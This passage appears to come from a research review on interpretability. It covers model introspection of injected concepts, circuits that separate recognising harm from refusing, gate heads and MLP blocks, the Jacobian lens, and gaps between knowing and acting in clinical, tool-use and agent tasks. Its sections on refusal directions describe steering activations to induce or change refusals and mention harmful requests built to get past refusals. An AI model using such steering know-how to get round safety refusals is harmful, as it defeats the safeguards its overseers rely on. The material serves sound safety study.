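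The location of an injection may be fairly easy to report, however. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked versions of OLMo 3 32B from different points in its training which of nine sentences contained an injection. Before any training, a linear probe on the model found the right sentence 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were still at chance. By the end of base training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. An injection thus leaves a trace that a probe can easily read, and the model later learns to use that trace in its answers.

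The base model's success seems to conflict with the finding that detection requires preference training. The results probably differ because the base model had to pick one of the nine sentences and could not answer "none". A model may need preference training to decide when to report, but not to find the altered sentence.

### Anomaly detection or introspection

A model could also answer correctly by noticing that something is unusual, without recognising that the change was internal. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the usual experiment can't separate these explanations, because every unusual trial is also an injected one. They added trials in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these trials as injections too. When given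 a third option, manipulation of the text, neither model could reliably tell text manipulation from injection.

Zou and colleagues reply that their models don't respond to just any disturbance. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors produced no more position reports than clean runs. Replacing a word in the list with the concept word, without an injection, also gave low accuracy, between 1% and 11%.

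The comparison with random vectors is weaker than it looks, because the concepts were the best 300 from a large vocabulary and the random vectors were unselected. Qwen's accuracy was only 1.7% on a sample of ordinary concepts that did poorly in the screening, compared with 0.8% on random vectors. Rubin and colleagues also show that a model can locate random vectors. Half of their injections used random directions, so OLMo's overall accuracy of 89.6% means it located at least 79% of those. Rubin and colleagues altered every word of a sentence and didn't allow "none" as an answer, which may explain why random vectors worked so much better in their experiment.

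The dispute is partly about what introspection means. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. Correct reports of an injection meet this standard fairly easily. Zou and colleagues also require that the report isn't a direct translation of the injected signal into words. They argue that the gate heads are evidence that the reports meet this requirement, since location information alone often fails to produce a report.

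Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents something about its own representations, in a process separate from its ordinary computation. They give the example of a rule that reports altered activations whenever their size exceeds a threshold, which could detect injections reliably without monitoring the model's state in any richer sense. The threshold would itself be a gate, since it withholds the report until the signal is large enough, so finding a gate can't by itself show that the model represents its own representations. They describe the work on gate features as a first step towards the evidence they want. But the top gate feature also responds to "no" in ordinary text, which suggests that the model is reusing a general mechanism for negative answers.

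## From recognising harmful content to refusing

A chatbot can answer a harmful request because it failed to recognise the harm, or because it recognised the harm and answered anyway. It can also refuse a request that it correctly represents as harmless. The response alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers look separately for the signal that a request is harmful and the signal that produces a refusal. If a component decides whether the model acts on the harm it recognises, that component should affect how strongly the harm signal influences the refusal signal.

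### Two directions at two tokens

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a "refusal direction" in the residual stream. Adding it made a model refuse harmless instructions, such as a request for three health benefits of yoga. Researchers usually compute this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Because models mostly refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, the direction could represent harm, refusal or both.

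Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate recognising harm from refusing in chat versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At each position, they computed one cluster for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, the harmful instructions it had answered and the harmless ones it had refused.

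At the last token of the instruction, the mistakes grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered was closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, they grouped by the model's response. This second pattern could also occur if the model reassessed the harm between the two tokens and got it wrong.

To test this, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish them. The researchers therefore added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Zhao and colleagues give these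 examples:

| Instruction | Direction added | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Refusal | No |

The refusal direction seems to promote words that models use to refuse, whatever those words mean in context. Adding it pushes the answer towards "No" even for the bomb, where "No" means that the request is harmless. If the direction represented harm, adding it should make the model answer "Certainly" about the cake.

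This is weaker evidence that the model's assessment of harm stays the same. A direction that raised the assessment slightly but raised the score of "No" a lot would produce the same answers. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader also pointed out that answering "No" isn't a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may encode something shallower than declining to answer. A steered model that wasn't told to choose between two words might decline in some cases and say something like "No" in others.

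The harm signal can be useful even when the model doesn't act on it. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier that labels a request by the cluster its activations are closest to. On one set of harmful requests designed to get past Qwen2's refusals, it correctly labelled 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

### How separate the directions are

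Later studies also found separate directions, but how much they overlap depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 and diverged most between layers 20 and 28. The same general structure appeared in five model families.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Harmful and harmless prompts differed most clearly along the harmfulness direction at layer 9. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to this direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. This change grew in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, though some of that growth may just reflect the residual stream, which usually gets larger with depth. Adding the harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, affected refusal words,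 but the effect faded before the output. This differs from Zhao and colleagues' result, so a harm signal may be enough to cause refusal in some models and not in others.

As with the robot arm's controller, near-right angles are weak evidence by themselves, and estimates of the angle from a few prompts can be badly wrong. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared a direction for politically sensitive content with one for harmful requests in the model Yi-1.5-9B. The cosine between them was 0.83 with eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, but fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs.

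Harmfulness may also be more than one signal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between types of harm, while refusal directions were more consistent. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* searched Gemma 2 2B for the features in layer 5 that would most increase activity along the refusal direction in layer 15. For a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, these included a feature for infectious disease. Adding it made the model refuse and mention a dangerous pathogen. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, adding a "scam" feature made the model refuse to explain how to scam people. Different kinds of recognised harm therefore seem able to increase the same refusal signal, though the study used only three prompts, all written to be close to the border between answering and refusing.

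### The same topic recognised, different responses

Political censorship shows the difference between recognition and response more clearly. The table gives probe accuracy for all four models in Frank's comparison and shows how people classified 32 Chinese-language responses from each model. A response could belong to several categories.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refusal |
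|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

High probe accuracy can be meaningless. Frank used 48 prompts, half of them sensitive, and Qwen3-8B has 4,096 activations per token. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can nearly always fit 48 prompts exactly, whatever their labels. When Frank shuffled the labels, probes still reached 100% accuracy on the prompts used to train them. They also reached 100% when separating prompts about food from prompts about technology.

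Testing on new prompts rules out this trivial success. With shuffled labels, accuracy on prompts left out of training fell to about 50%, which is chance. The accuracies in the table come from a stricter test, in which Frank trained a probe on five political topics and tested it on a sixth. The probes must therefore have detected something the topics share.

The exact percentages are less reliable because each test used only two to eight prompts and Frank reported the accuracy of the best layer. GLM-4's accuracy averaged 78.8% across a range of middle and late layers chosen in advance, compared with 94.8% in the table.

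A model can also recognise a topic without having learned any special response to it. Probes detected political content in Yi-1.5-9B, but the model refused none of the political questions in English and 6.2% in Chinese. Frank concludes that Yi's training never connected recognition to censorship. This is plausible, though Frank excluded Yi from the main results because of problems with the data. If the conclusion is right, Yi's failure to refuse can be explained without a component that blocks refusal.

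### A gate head and its amplifiers

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank looks for the components that turn recognition into refusal, using political censorship and harmful requests as test cases. In the proposed circuit, one attention head in the middle of the network acts as a gate. Later heads, called amplifiers, strengthen the signal towards refusal.

In Qwen3-8B, the signal that separates sensitive prompts from matched controls forms in layers 15 and 16, and the proposed gate is an attention head in layer 17. This head attends to the sensitive word in sensitive prompts and to punctuation in controls with the same sentence structure. The amplifiers attend mainly to formatting and position tokens, so they seem to respond to what earlier components have written rather than to the sensitive word.

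Direct logit attribution misses the gate, ranking it 292nd of Qwen's 1,152 heads, and between 277th and 314th under four variants of the score. Heads near the end of the network rank highest because they write directly towards refusal words. The gate instead writes strongly along the direction that separates sensitive from control prompts, and by that measure it ranks second among all heads up to its layer.

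Frank used a second screening test to choose ten candidate heads, then exchanged each head's activations between sensitive and control prompts. Let ℓ be the negative log-likelihood per token of the answer that the model gives to the control prompt, so a high ℓ means that the model is unlikely to give this answer. The gap between the two prompts is

G = ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(control).

The two effects of exchanging a head are

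necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, head from control)] / G

sufficiency = [ℓ(control, head from sensitive) − ℓ(control)] / G.

Necessity and sufficiency are the noising and denoising effects of activation patching, each divided by the gap in ℓ between the sensitive prompt and the control. Qwen's gate head had a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. If ℓ were 3 for the sensitive prompt and 1 for the control, replacing the head's activation with the one from the other prompt would lower the 3 to about 2.98 or raise the 1 to about 1.01.

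The effects are tiny, but unlikely to be due to chance. Frank multiplied necessity by sufficiency to get a joint score, and none of 10,000 random reassignments of the signs of the effects produced a score as high as the gate's. The gate also scored highest of the ten candidates, but Frank did not run the exchange on the other 1,142 heads, so a stronger gate could be among them.

### Comparing three models

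Frank found similar candidates in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. The interaction below is necessity minus sufficiency, which equals the two-by-two interaction between the head and everything else that differs between the prompts:

| Model | Gate's layer | Necessity | Sufficiency | Interaction | Later heads weakened by removing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | +0.79 points | 5 of 6 |
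| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | +0.06 points | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | +7.11 points | 2 of 3 |

An enabling gate should have a positive interaction, and Gemma's head fits this description best. In Phi, the head adds almost the same amount whichever prompt the rest of the network is processing, so this measure gives little reason to call it a gate. However, the interaction covers everything that differs between the prompts, not just the recognition signal.

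The effect on later heads is better evidence that the proposed gate acts through other components. In a check on 20 pairs of prompts, removing Qwen's gate weakened the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average. Removing random heads from similar depths weakened them by 3.9%, and removing the most influential of these ten heads weakened them by 7.7%. The gate matters more than a typical head, but most of the later heads' contribution remains without it. The sixth head in Qwen contributed more after the removal, as did one later head in each of the other models. Frank's word for the gate, "trigger", sounds too strong because the later heads receive only some of their signal from it.

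The effect on actual responses is even less certain. Phi refused all 30 harmful requests both with and without its gate head. In a separate sample labelled by people, it refused 33 of 33 with the head and 32 of 33 without it. Other components may compensate when the head is removed, or Phi may favour refusal so strongly that losing the head's contribution doesn't change the outcome. These results don't show that the head controls whether Phi refuses.

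Frank also screened nine other models with up to 72 billion parameters. The best candidates had necessities between 1.0% and 4.7%, but Frank did not test whether removing them affected later heads.

### The role of MLP blocks

Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, MLP blocks supplied about 23% of the direct contribution to refusal on varied prompts and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. When Frank exchanged components and measured the effect on the recognition direction instead of the answer, the most important MLP layers scored 5.2 to 8.7, compared with roughly 2 for the gate head. An MLP layer is much larger than one head, so its larger effect isn't surprising. Frank did not split these layers into features, so any gates inside them remain unidentified.

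*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 base models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to their chat versions. In the base models, attention outputs already carried stronger signals of harmfulness than MLP outputs did, especially in early layers. Further training did not consistently make harm easier to decode. In the chat models, most of the signal towards refusal came from MLP blocks. Further training therefore seems to change how the models use information about harm more than whether they have it.

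Interventions support this order. Changing attention outputs altered the signal towards refusal, but this effect was much smaller when the researchers restored the original outputs of later MLP blocks. Much of attention's influence on refusal must therefore pass through those blocks. This is consistent with Frank's account, because a gate head could affect both later heads and MLP blocks. *From Detection to Refusal* also finds "safety neurons" in the MLP blocks, alongside its detection and refusal heads.

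Refusal can also come long after recognition. In six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering, harmfulness could be decoded throughout the reasoning, but the MLP blocks pushed strongly towards refusal mainly at the start of the answer. A gate that opens when the answer begins could explain this delay. The MLP blocks might also just respond to the token that starts the answer, which would make that token the enabling signal.

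### Refusal without attention heads

If refusal depended on attention heads, models without them should need a different mechanism. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. It has no attention and carries information from earlier tokens in a running state h, which it updates at each token:

hₜ = exp(ΔₜA)hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

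Here x is the input, A is fixed after training, and the model computes Δ and B from x. Δ, called the step size, is designed to act as a gate. If A = −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, while a step size of 2 keeps 14% and gives the new token 20 times as much weight.

Experiments on the step size, Δ, suggest that a component can be a gate in the architecture and carry information about harm without controlling refusal. On prompts matched for wording and structure, a probe for harmfulness had an AUROC of 0.95 on Δ and 0.99 on the layer's output, compared with 0.54 for a probe that used only surface features. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced Δ with a constant, harmfulness remained just as decodable from the layer's output. The model refused 23 of 24 harmful prompts, compared with 22 before the change, though this sample is small.

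Attention and state-space models may still represent harm in similar ways. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon-Mamba, then fitted a rotation that aligned Llama's activations with Falcon-Mamba's. A harm probe trained on Llama then also worked on Falcon-Mamba. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.33, so the transfer depended on matching the models' responses to the same content.

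Their experiments also show that refusal signals in transformers aren't limited to attention heads. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a refusal direction computed from MLP outputs was at least as effective at inducing refusal as one computed from attention outputs. However, both directions came from harmful and harmless prompts, so they don't separate harmfulness from refusal the way Zhao and colleagues tried to. In Falcon-Mamba, strengthening the direction their probe used to classify harm did not control refusal, which again suggests that recognising harm and refusing depend on different signals.

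Codestral-Mamba, a state-space model for writing code, recognises harmful prompts but rarely refuses them. A probe separated them from harmless prompts perfectly. Bosco and Srinivasan tried to make the model refuse by strengthening the direction that works in Falcon-Mamba, recomputed for this model, but it never refused at any strength that left its text coherent. They attribute this to its light safety training, which would mean that the model has little refusal behaviour for a gate to switch on.

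## Information a model holds but does not state or act on

A probe can find information in a model's activations that never appears in the model's output. A gate may be blocking that information, but there are at least three other explanations. The information may have no pathway to the output, it may reach the output but be outweighed by a stronger signal, or the probe may be computing the answer from other information in the activations.

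A toy example helps to tell these apart. Let the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival be

m = w × s × (1 − g) − 3,

where s is the strength of the signal, w is the strength of its connection to the output, g is a blocking gate and 3 is the rival's head start. The model answers correctly only if m is positive.

| Explanation | s, w, g | Lead | Lead after doubling s | Lead after setting g to 0 |
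|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active blocking | 4, 1, 1 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| No pathway | 4, 0, 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Signal too weak | 2, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Probe does the work | 0, 1, 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

A probe could be accurate in every row, even the last, where the model never computes s and the probe computes it instead. Neither intervention can distinguish this case from a missing pathway, so researchers also need to check how well a classifier does with only the input text. Amplifying the signal also can't rule out a gate. With s = 4 and a half-closed gate (g = 0.5), the lead is −1, and doubling the signal raises it to 1, as in the third row.

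### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that needs no labelled examples. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for words that a model is poised to say, either now or later. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the first on the second. E averages it over positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, they compute

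lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where W_U is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation. The result is a ranked list of words. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the simpler method of applying the unembedding directly to an earlier layer.

A word ranks highly if the activation tends to promote it across many contexts, whether or not it does so in the current one. A high-ranking word therefore has some pathway to the output on average, which an ordinary probe can't show. The lens is still a linear approximation, and it covers only concepts with single-token names.

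Experiments with the lens also suggest why steering along a probe's direction can fail. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for unstated steps in a chain of reasoning, such as China in a question that only hints at the country. Lens directions made up roughly 10% to 15% of each probe's variance. When the researchers replaced only this part with the same part of another concept's probe, the answer changed to match the new concept in 61% of trials. Replacing the rest of the probe changed the answer to match in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions. Most of a probe's direction may therefore have little effect on the answer.

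### Concepts held in mind during another task

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word in several layers was "orange". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither task appeared in the copied sentence.

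In the last few layers, the lens switched to "edly", the next piece of text the model had to write. Abstract concepts appear from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, after which the lens mostly shows the imminent output. The lens would show a similar shift even without a gate that shuts out everything else, because at the last layer no attention heads remain to carry an activation to later positions, so J only rescales it and the lens gives the next-token prediction by definition. "Orange" may still be in the stream, and later positions can still read it from earlier layers.

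Telling the model to ignore a concept worked only partly. The concept appeared in the lens less often than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when the prompt never mentioned it. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the words "damn" and "failure" also often appeared when suppression failed. But just mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. The mention may therefore account for the whole increase, and the instruction to ignore the concept may have made it appear less often.

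A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the current output. In Spanish passages, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the lens directions. The model then named French as the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about as often during that task. The model must use other information about the language to continue the text. The word's effect depends on the task, as it would with an enabling gate, but the tasks also have different outputs, and the swap doesn't identify a component responsible for the difference.

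### Avoiding a word

The best evidence for active blocking comes from a test inspired by two neuroscientists and described in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Claude read passages that implied a concept without naming it, such as one that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It had to name either the concept, France, or something else of the same kind.

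Gurnee and colleagues then removed the concept's lens direction. In the later workspace layers, this made the model less likely to produce the word under both instructions. In the earlier layers, it left naming nearly intact but made the model fail to avoid the word about five times as often. The early signal therefore seems to drive a component that suppresses the word when the instruction is to avoid it. This is a little like L10H7 in GPT-2 small, which suppresses "love" only when "love" is predicted. The experiment identifies the input that the suppression depends on, but not which component performs it or whether that component gates the word's logit or subtracts from it.

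Dehaene and Naccache also have reservations about the larger comparison with the brain. In global workspace theory, which they helped develop, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many brain systems can read. They call its sudden entry after crossing a threshold "ignition", and their first draft noted that Anthropic hadn't demonstrated this. The lens finds about 25 active concepts at once, while human working memory holds three or four items. It also finds directions spread over ordinary units instead of a dedicated population of neurons, and a transformer has no loops to sustain activity within a single pass.

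Later analyses answer some of these points. The 25 words seem to express only about six distinct ideas. When the researchers mixed the input vectors of two countries, activations in early layers followed the proportions of the mixture, but starting at about layer 38 (on the 100-point scale) they jumped from one country to the other at a threshold. The jump could come from a gate on entry to the workspace or from competition between the representations of the two countries. The lack of dedicated units is a bigger obstacle to finding a gate, because there is no obvious set of neurons to remove.

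### Forbidden concepts

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether forbidding a concept removes it from a model's activations. They trained probes for 17 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B and gave the model prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" with different additions. They excluded responses in which the model used a forbidden word. These are the average probe scores at layer 1, where the effect of direct prohibition was largest when they averaged activations over all tokens:

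| Addition to the prompt | Probe score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Do not mention the white bear | 0.79 |
| Do not mention or allude to a large white arctic mammal | 0.66 |
| Include the white bear | 0.76 |

The forbidden concept was much easier to decode than an absent one, but generally not easier than one the model had to include. The study therefore doesn't reproduce the strongest form of the human "white bear" effect, in which trying to suppress a thought makes it more accessible than usual.

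The third row controls for mentioning the word "bear" in the prompt, which a probe could otherwise detect. The score stayed high, and similar tests in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B gave the same result. But the control rules out only detection of the word itself. The description still identifies the animal, so a probe that detects the prompt's meaning would also score high.

The models never used the word when the instruction forbade it, but used it in 10% of responses when the prompt left the concept out. The responses were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may need to represent a concept to avoid it, but they describe their evidence as correlational. The test with "France" supports the same idea with an intervention, though in a different model.

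### Clinical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action. A probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's replies flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action.

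AUROC and detection rate are different measures, so comparing them considerably overstates the gap between the probe and the model. On accuracy, the probe scored 96% and the model 70%. The researchers also identified warnings by searching for keywords, and a refined search raised the detection rate to 72.9%.

The probe may also have learned much of the distinction itself instead of reading it from the model. Its AUROC was already 96.4% at the earliest layer, which suggests that the wording of a case was nearly enough to classify it. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, whereas 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that only told invented cases from real ones would therefore have an AUROC of about 83% and be right 80% of the time, which is better than the model's own replies.

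Basu and colleagues tried four ways to correct the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through thousands of labelled concepts, and the others used Qwen:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts in Steerling set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts in Steerling set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
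| 20 sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Correction direction at layer 22, highest strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Correction direction at layer 23, highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Setting the autoencoder features changed no replies, and neither did setting random features. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. The intervention may also have been too small to test anything, because it set only 20 features when about 1,455 were active on each token.

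The correction directions are the average difference between detected and missed hazards. At ordinary strength, they lost as many hazards as they corrected. At high strength they helped, which suggests that the signal was too weak in a minority of cases. But if a component that blocks the signal was more active on the missed hazards, the same direction would also have reduced its activity, so the result can't distinguish a weak signal from a blocked one. The comparison also covers only hazards, so it doesn't show whether strong steering caused false alarms on benign cases.

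### Tool calls

A model with a calculator should use it for problems it can't reliably solve alone. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as needed if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By that standard, four models made the wrong choice about whether to call a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

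Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call it. The two probes' directions partly aligned in some middle layers but became nearly orthogonal in the late layers of the last token, just before the output. In the two models whose errors they traced, the "needed" probe was usually right, often with high confidence, when the model made the wrong choice. They conclude that the main problem is turning recognition of whether a tool is needed into the right action.

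The angle between the probes is weak evidence for this, because it partly reflects the same errors it is meant to explain. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the correlation between needing a tool and calling one is only 0.22, so accurate probes for the two labels would tend to have different directions anyway. The "needed" probe may also rely on how long or complicated a problem looks. As Cheng and colleagues point out, factual questions have fewer such clues, and the probes did worse on them.

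A gate that blocks tool calls could explain only some of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B failed to call a needed calculator on 30.1% of arithmetic problems, but Qwen3-8B missed needed calls on only 3.5% and made unnecessary calls on 38.2%.

Cheng and colleagues also used the "needed" probe to force or forbid calls, which reduced errors by 35% to 77%. The largest reduction was for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, from 41.6% to 9.4%. Much of this reduction didn't require the probe, because never calling the calculator would have been wrong only about 14% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, never calling would have been wrong about 41% of the time and the probe reduced errors to 14.8%, so the model's activations clearly contain useful information. But because the probe made these decisions, the results don't show that the model has a pathway for using that information itself.

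### A correct answer that loses

Information can reach the logits and still not determine the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a simple example. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 equally often, and the logits for the two answers are 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is always negative, so the model always answers 0. But the second logit is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so its value determines the correct answer. A probe could therefore be right every time the model is wrong, even though no information has been lost.

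One study tested whether Pythia models hold correct answers that they do not state. It gave them lists pairing entities with tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one pair. Late in the training of the 1.4B model, a decoder trained on the final residual stream did no better on the model's errors than one trained on the logits. This test is inconclusive because the decoders were right only 14.0% and 18.1% of the time, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among the six listed tasks. However, the median gap on errors between the highest logit and the correct answer's logit fell from 2.9 to 1.6 during training, so the correct answer came closer to being chosen.

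The researchers also steered the model away from its wrong answer and towards another one. The table shows how many errors this repaired:

| Training step | Errors | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By step 8,000, an edit towards the correct answer could usually change the output, so a pathway connected the edited layer to the output. Steering towards the probe's answer repaired fewer errors at that step, possibly because the probe was often wrong. By the end of training, steering this way raised accuracy on all trials from 32.3% to 75.3%. Either a signal that is too weak or a partly closed gate would explain these results well. The edits were also large, at half the length of the residual stream vector.

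### Agents that act against their information

Ravulapalli and Chadha were motivated by coding agents. In a collection of 11,583 attempts to repair software, 27% of the failed attempts involved an agent opening a file that needed changing but never editing it. They don't claim that these omissions have the same cause as the errors in Pythia.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler agent, gpt-oss-20b moving through a small maze with a key and a locked door. Before the model began reasoning, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and placed it within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time. The prompt contained the map and stated whether the agent had the key, so the probes may only have recovered information from the prompt. In three examples, the model correctly reported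 that a wall blocked its way and still chose that direction.

To measure such inconsistencies, Okcu and colleagues estimated how much the model values each state from the moves it makes. The belief–action gap is then

R = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move),

where both expectations use the probes' estimate of the current state. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes' estimates became less precise. But the value estimates are poor. They predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, when guessing among four moves would give 25%. The researchers also fitted them separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are hard to compare.

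The model also seems to settle on a move well before stating it. When the researchers forced a choice at different points in the reasoning, the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the text stated a decision explicitly, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier. The delay may simply mean that the model had more reasoning to write first.

Replacing the reasoning with text from another decision gave that decision's move a probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the original move. Editing activations had much less effect. Steering up to 12 of the last reasoning tokens towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same as steering in a random direction. Replacing the whole activations at those tokens succeeded in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Attention heads could still attend to the earlier text, so the edits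 probably missed much of the pathway. The results suggest that these few tokens don't control the move by themselves, but they don't show that a gate blocks the information.

### Tests that could reveal a gate

| Result | Best-supported explanation | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to avoid "France" after early ablation | Active blocking | Find the component that reads the early signal and lowers the word's score |
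| "Spanish" in the lens while continuing a passage | No important pathway for that task | Patch components from a run that asks for the language |
| Forbidden concepts | Undecided, since the prompt describes the concept | Remove the concept while the model writes and see whether the word returns |
| Clinical hazards | Probe does much of the work, with a weak signal in some cases | Repeat with hazardous and benign cases from the same source |
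| Tool calls | Mixed, with errors in both directions | Vary the "needed" signal and measure the logit for starting a tool call |
| Pairs in a list | Signal too weak | Restore components from correct runs without strengthening the signal |
| Moves in a maze | Pathway mostly through the reasoning text | Block attention to that text, then repeat the activation edits |

Researchers could look for a gate with the two-by-two test, using only values that the signal and the candidate component take naturally. For clinical hazards, they could write pairs of messages that differ only in one dangerous detail and copy the activations that represent this detail from one message to the other. Separately, they could set the candidate component to its state from a hazard that the model flagged or from one that it missed. They would compare how much the dangerous detail raises the logit for urgent advice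 in each state. If the effect is equally small in both, they could test whether a stronger signal would be enough.

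## Why gates are hard to isolate

The two-by-two test needs a candidate component, but the gating in a real model may be spread over hundreds of features. Later layers may compensate when a researcher removes a gate, and an intervention can produce an effect that never occurs when the model runs normally. Even when researchers find the right component, it may both carry the signal and control whether the model acts on it.

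### Signals spread over many components

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Two units can hold three features, for example, if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network can read A by measuring activity along A's direction. The result is 1 when only A is active and −0.5 when only B or C is active, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. This works well as long as the features are rarely active together. If A and B are both active, the reading for A falls to 0.5.

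Features interfere less in larger spaces. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so one active feature barely disturbs another. The interference still adds up, reaching about 0.36 if 100 other features are active.

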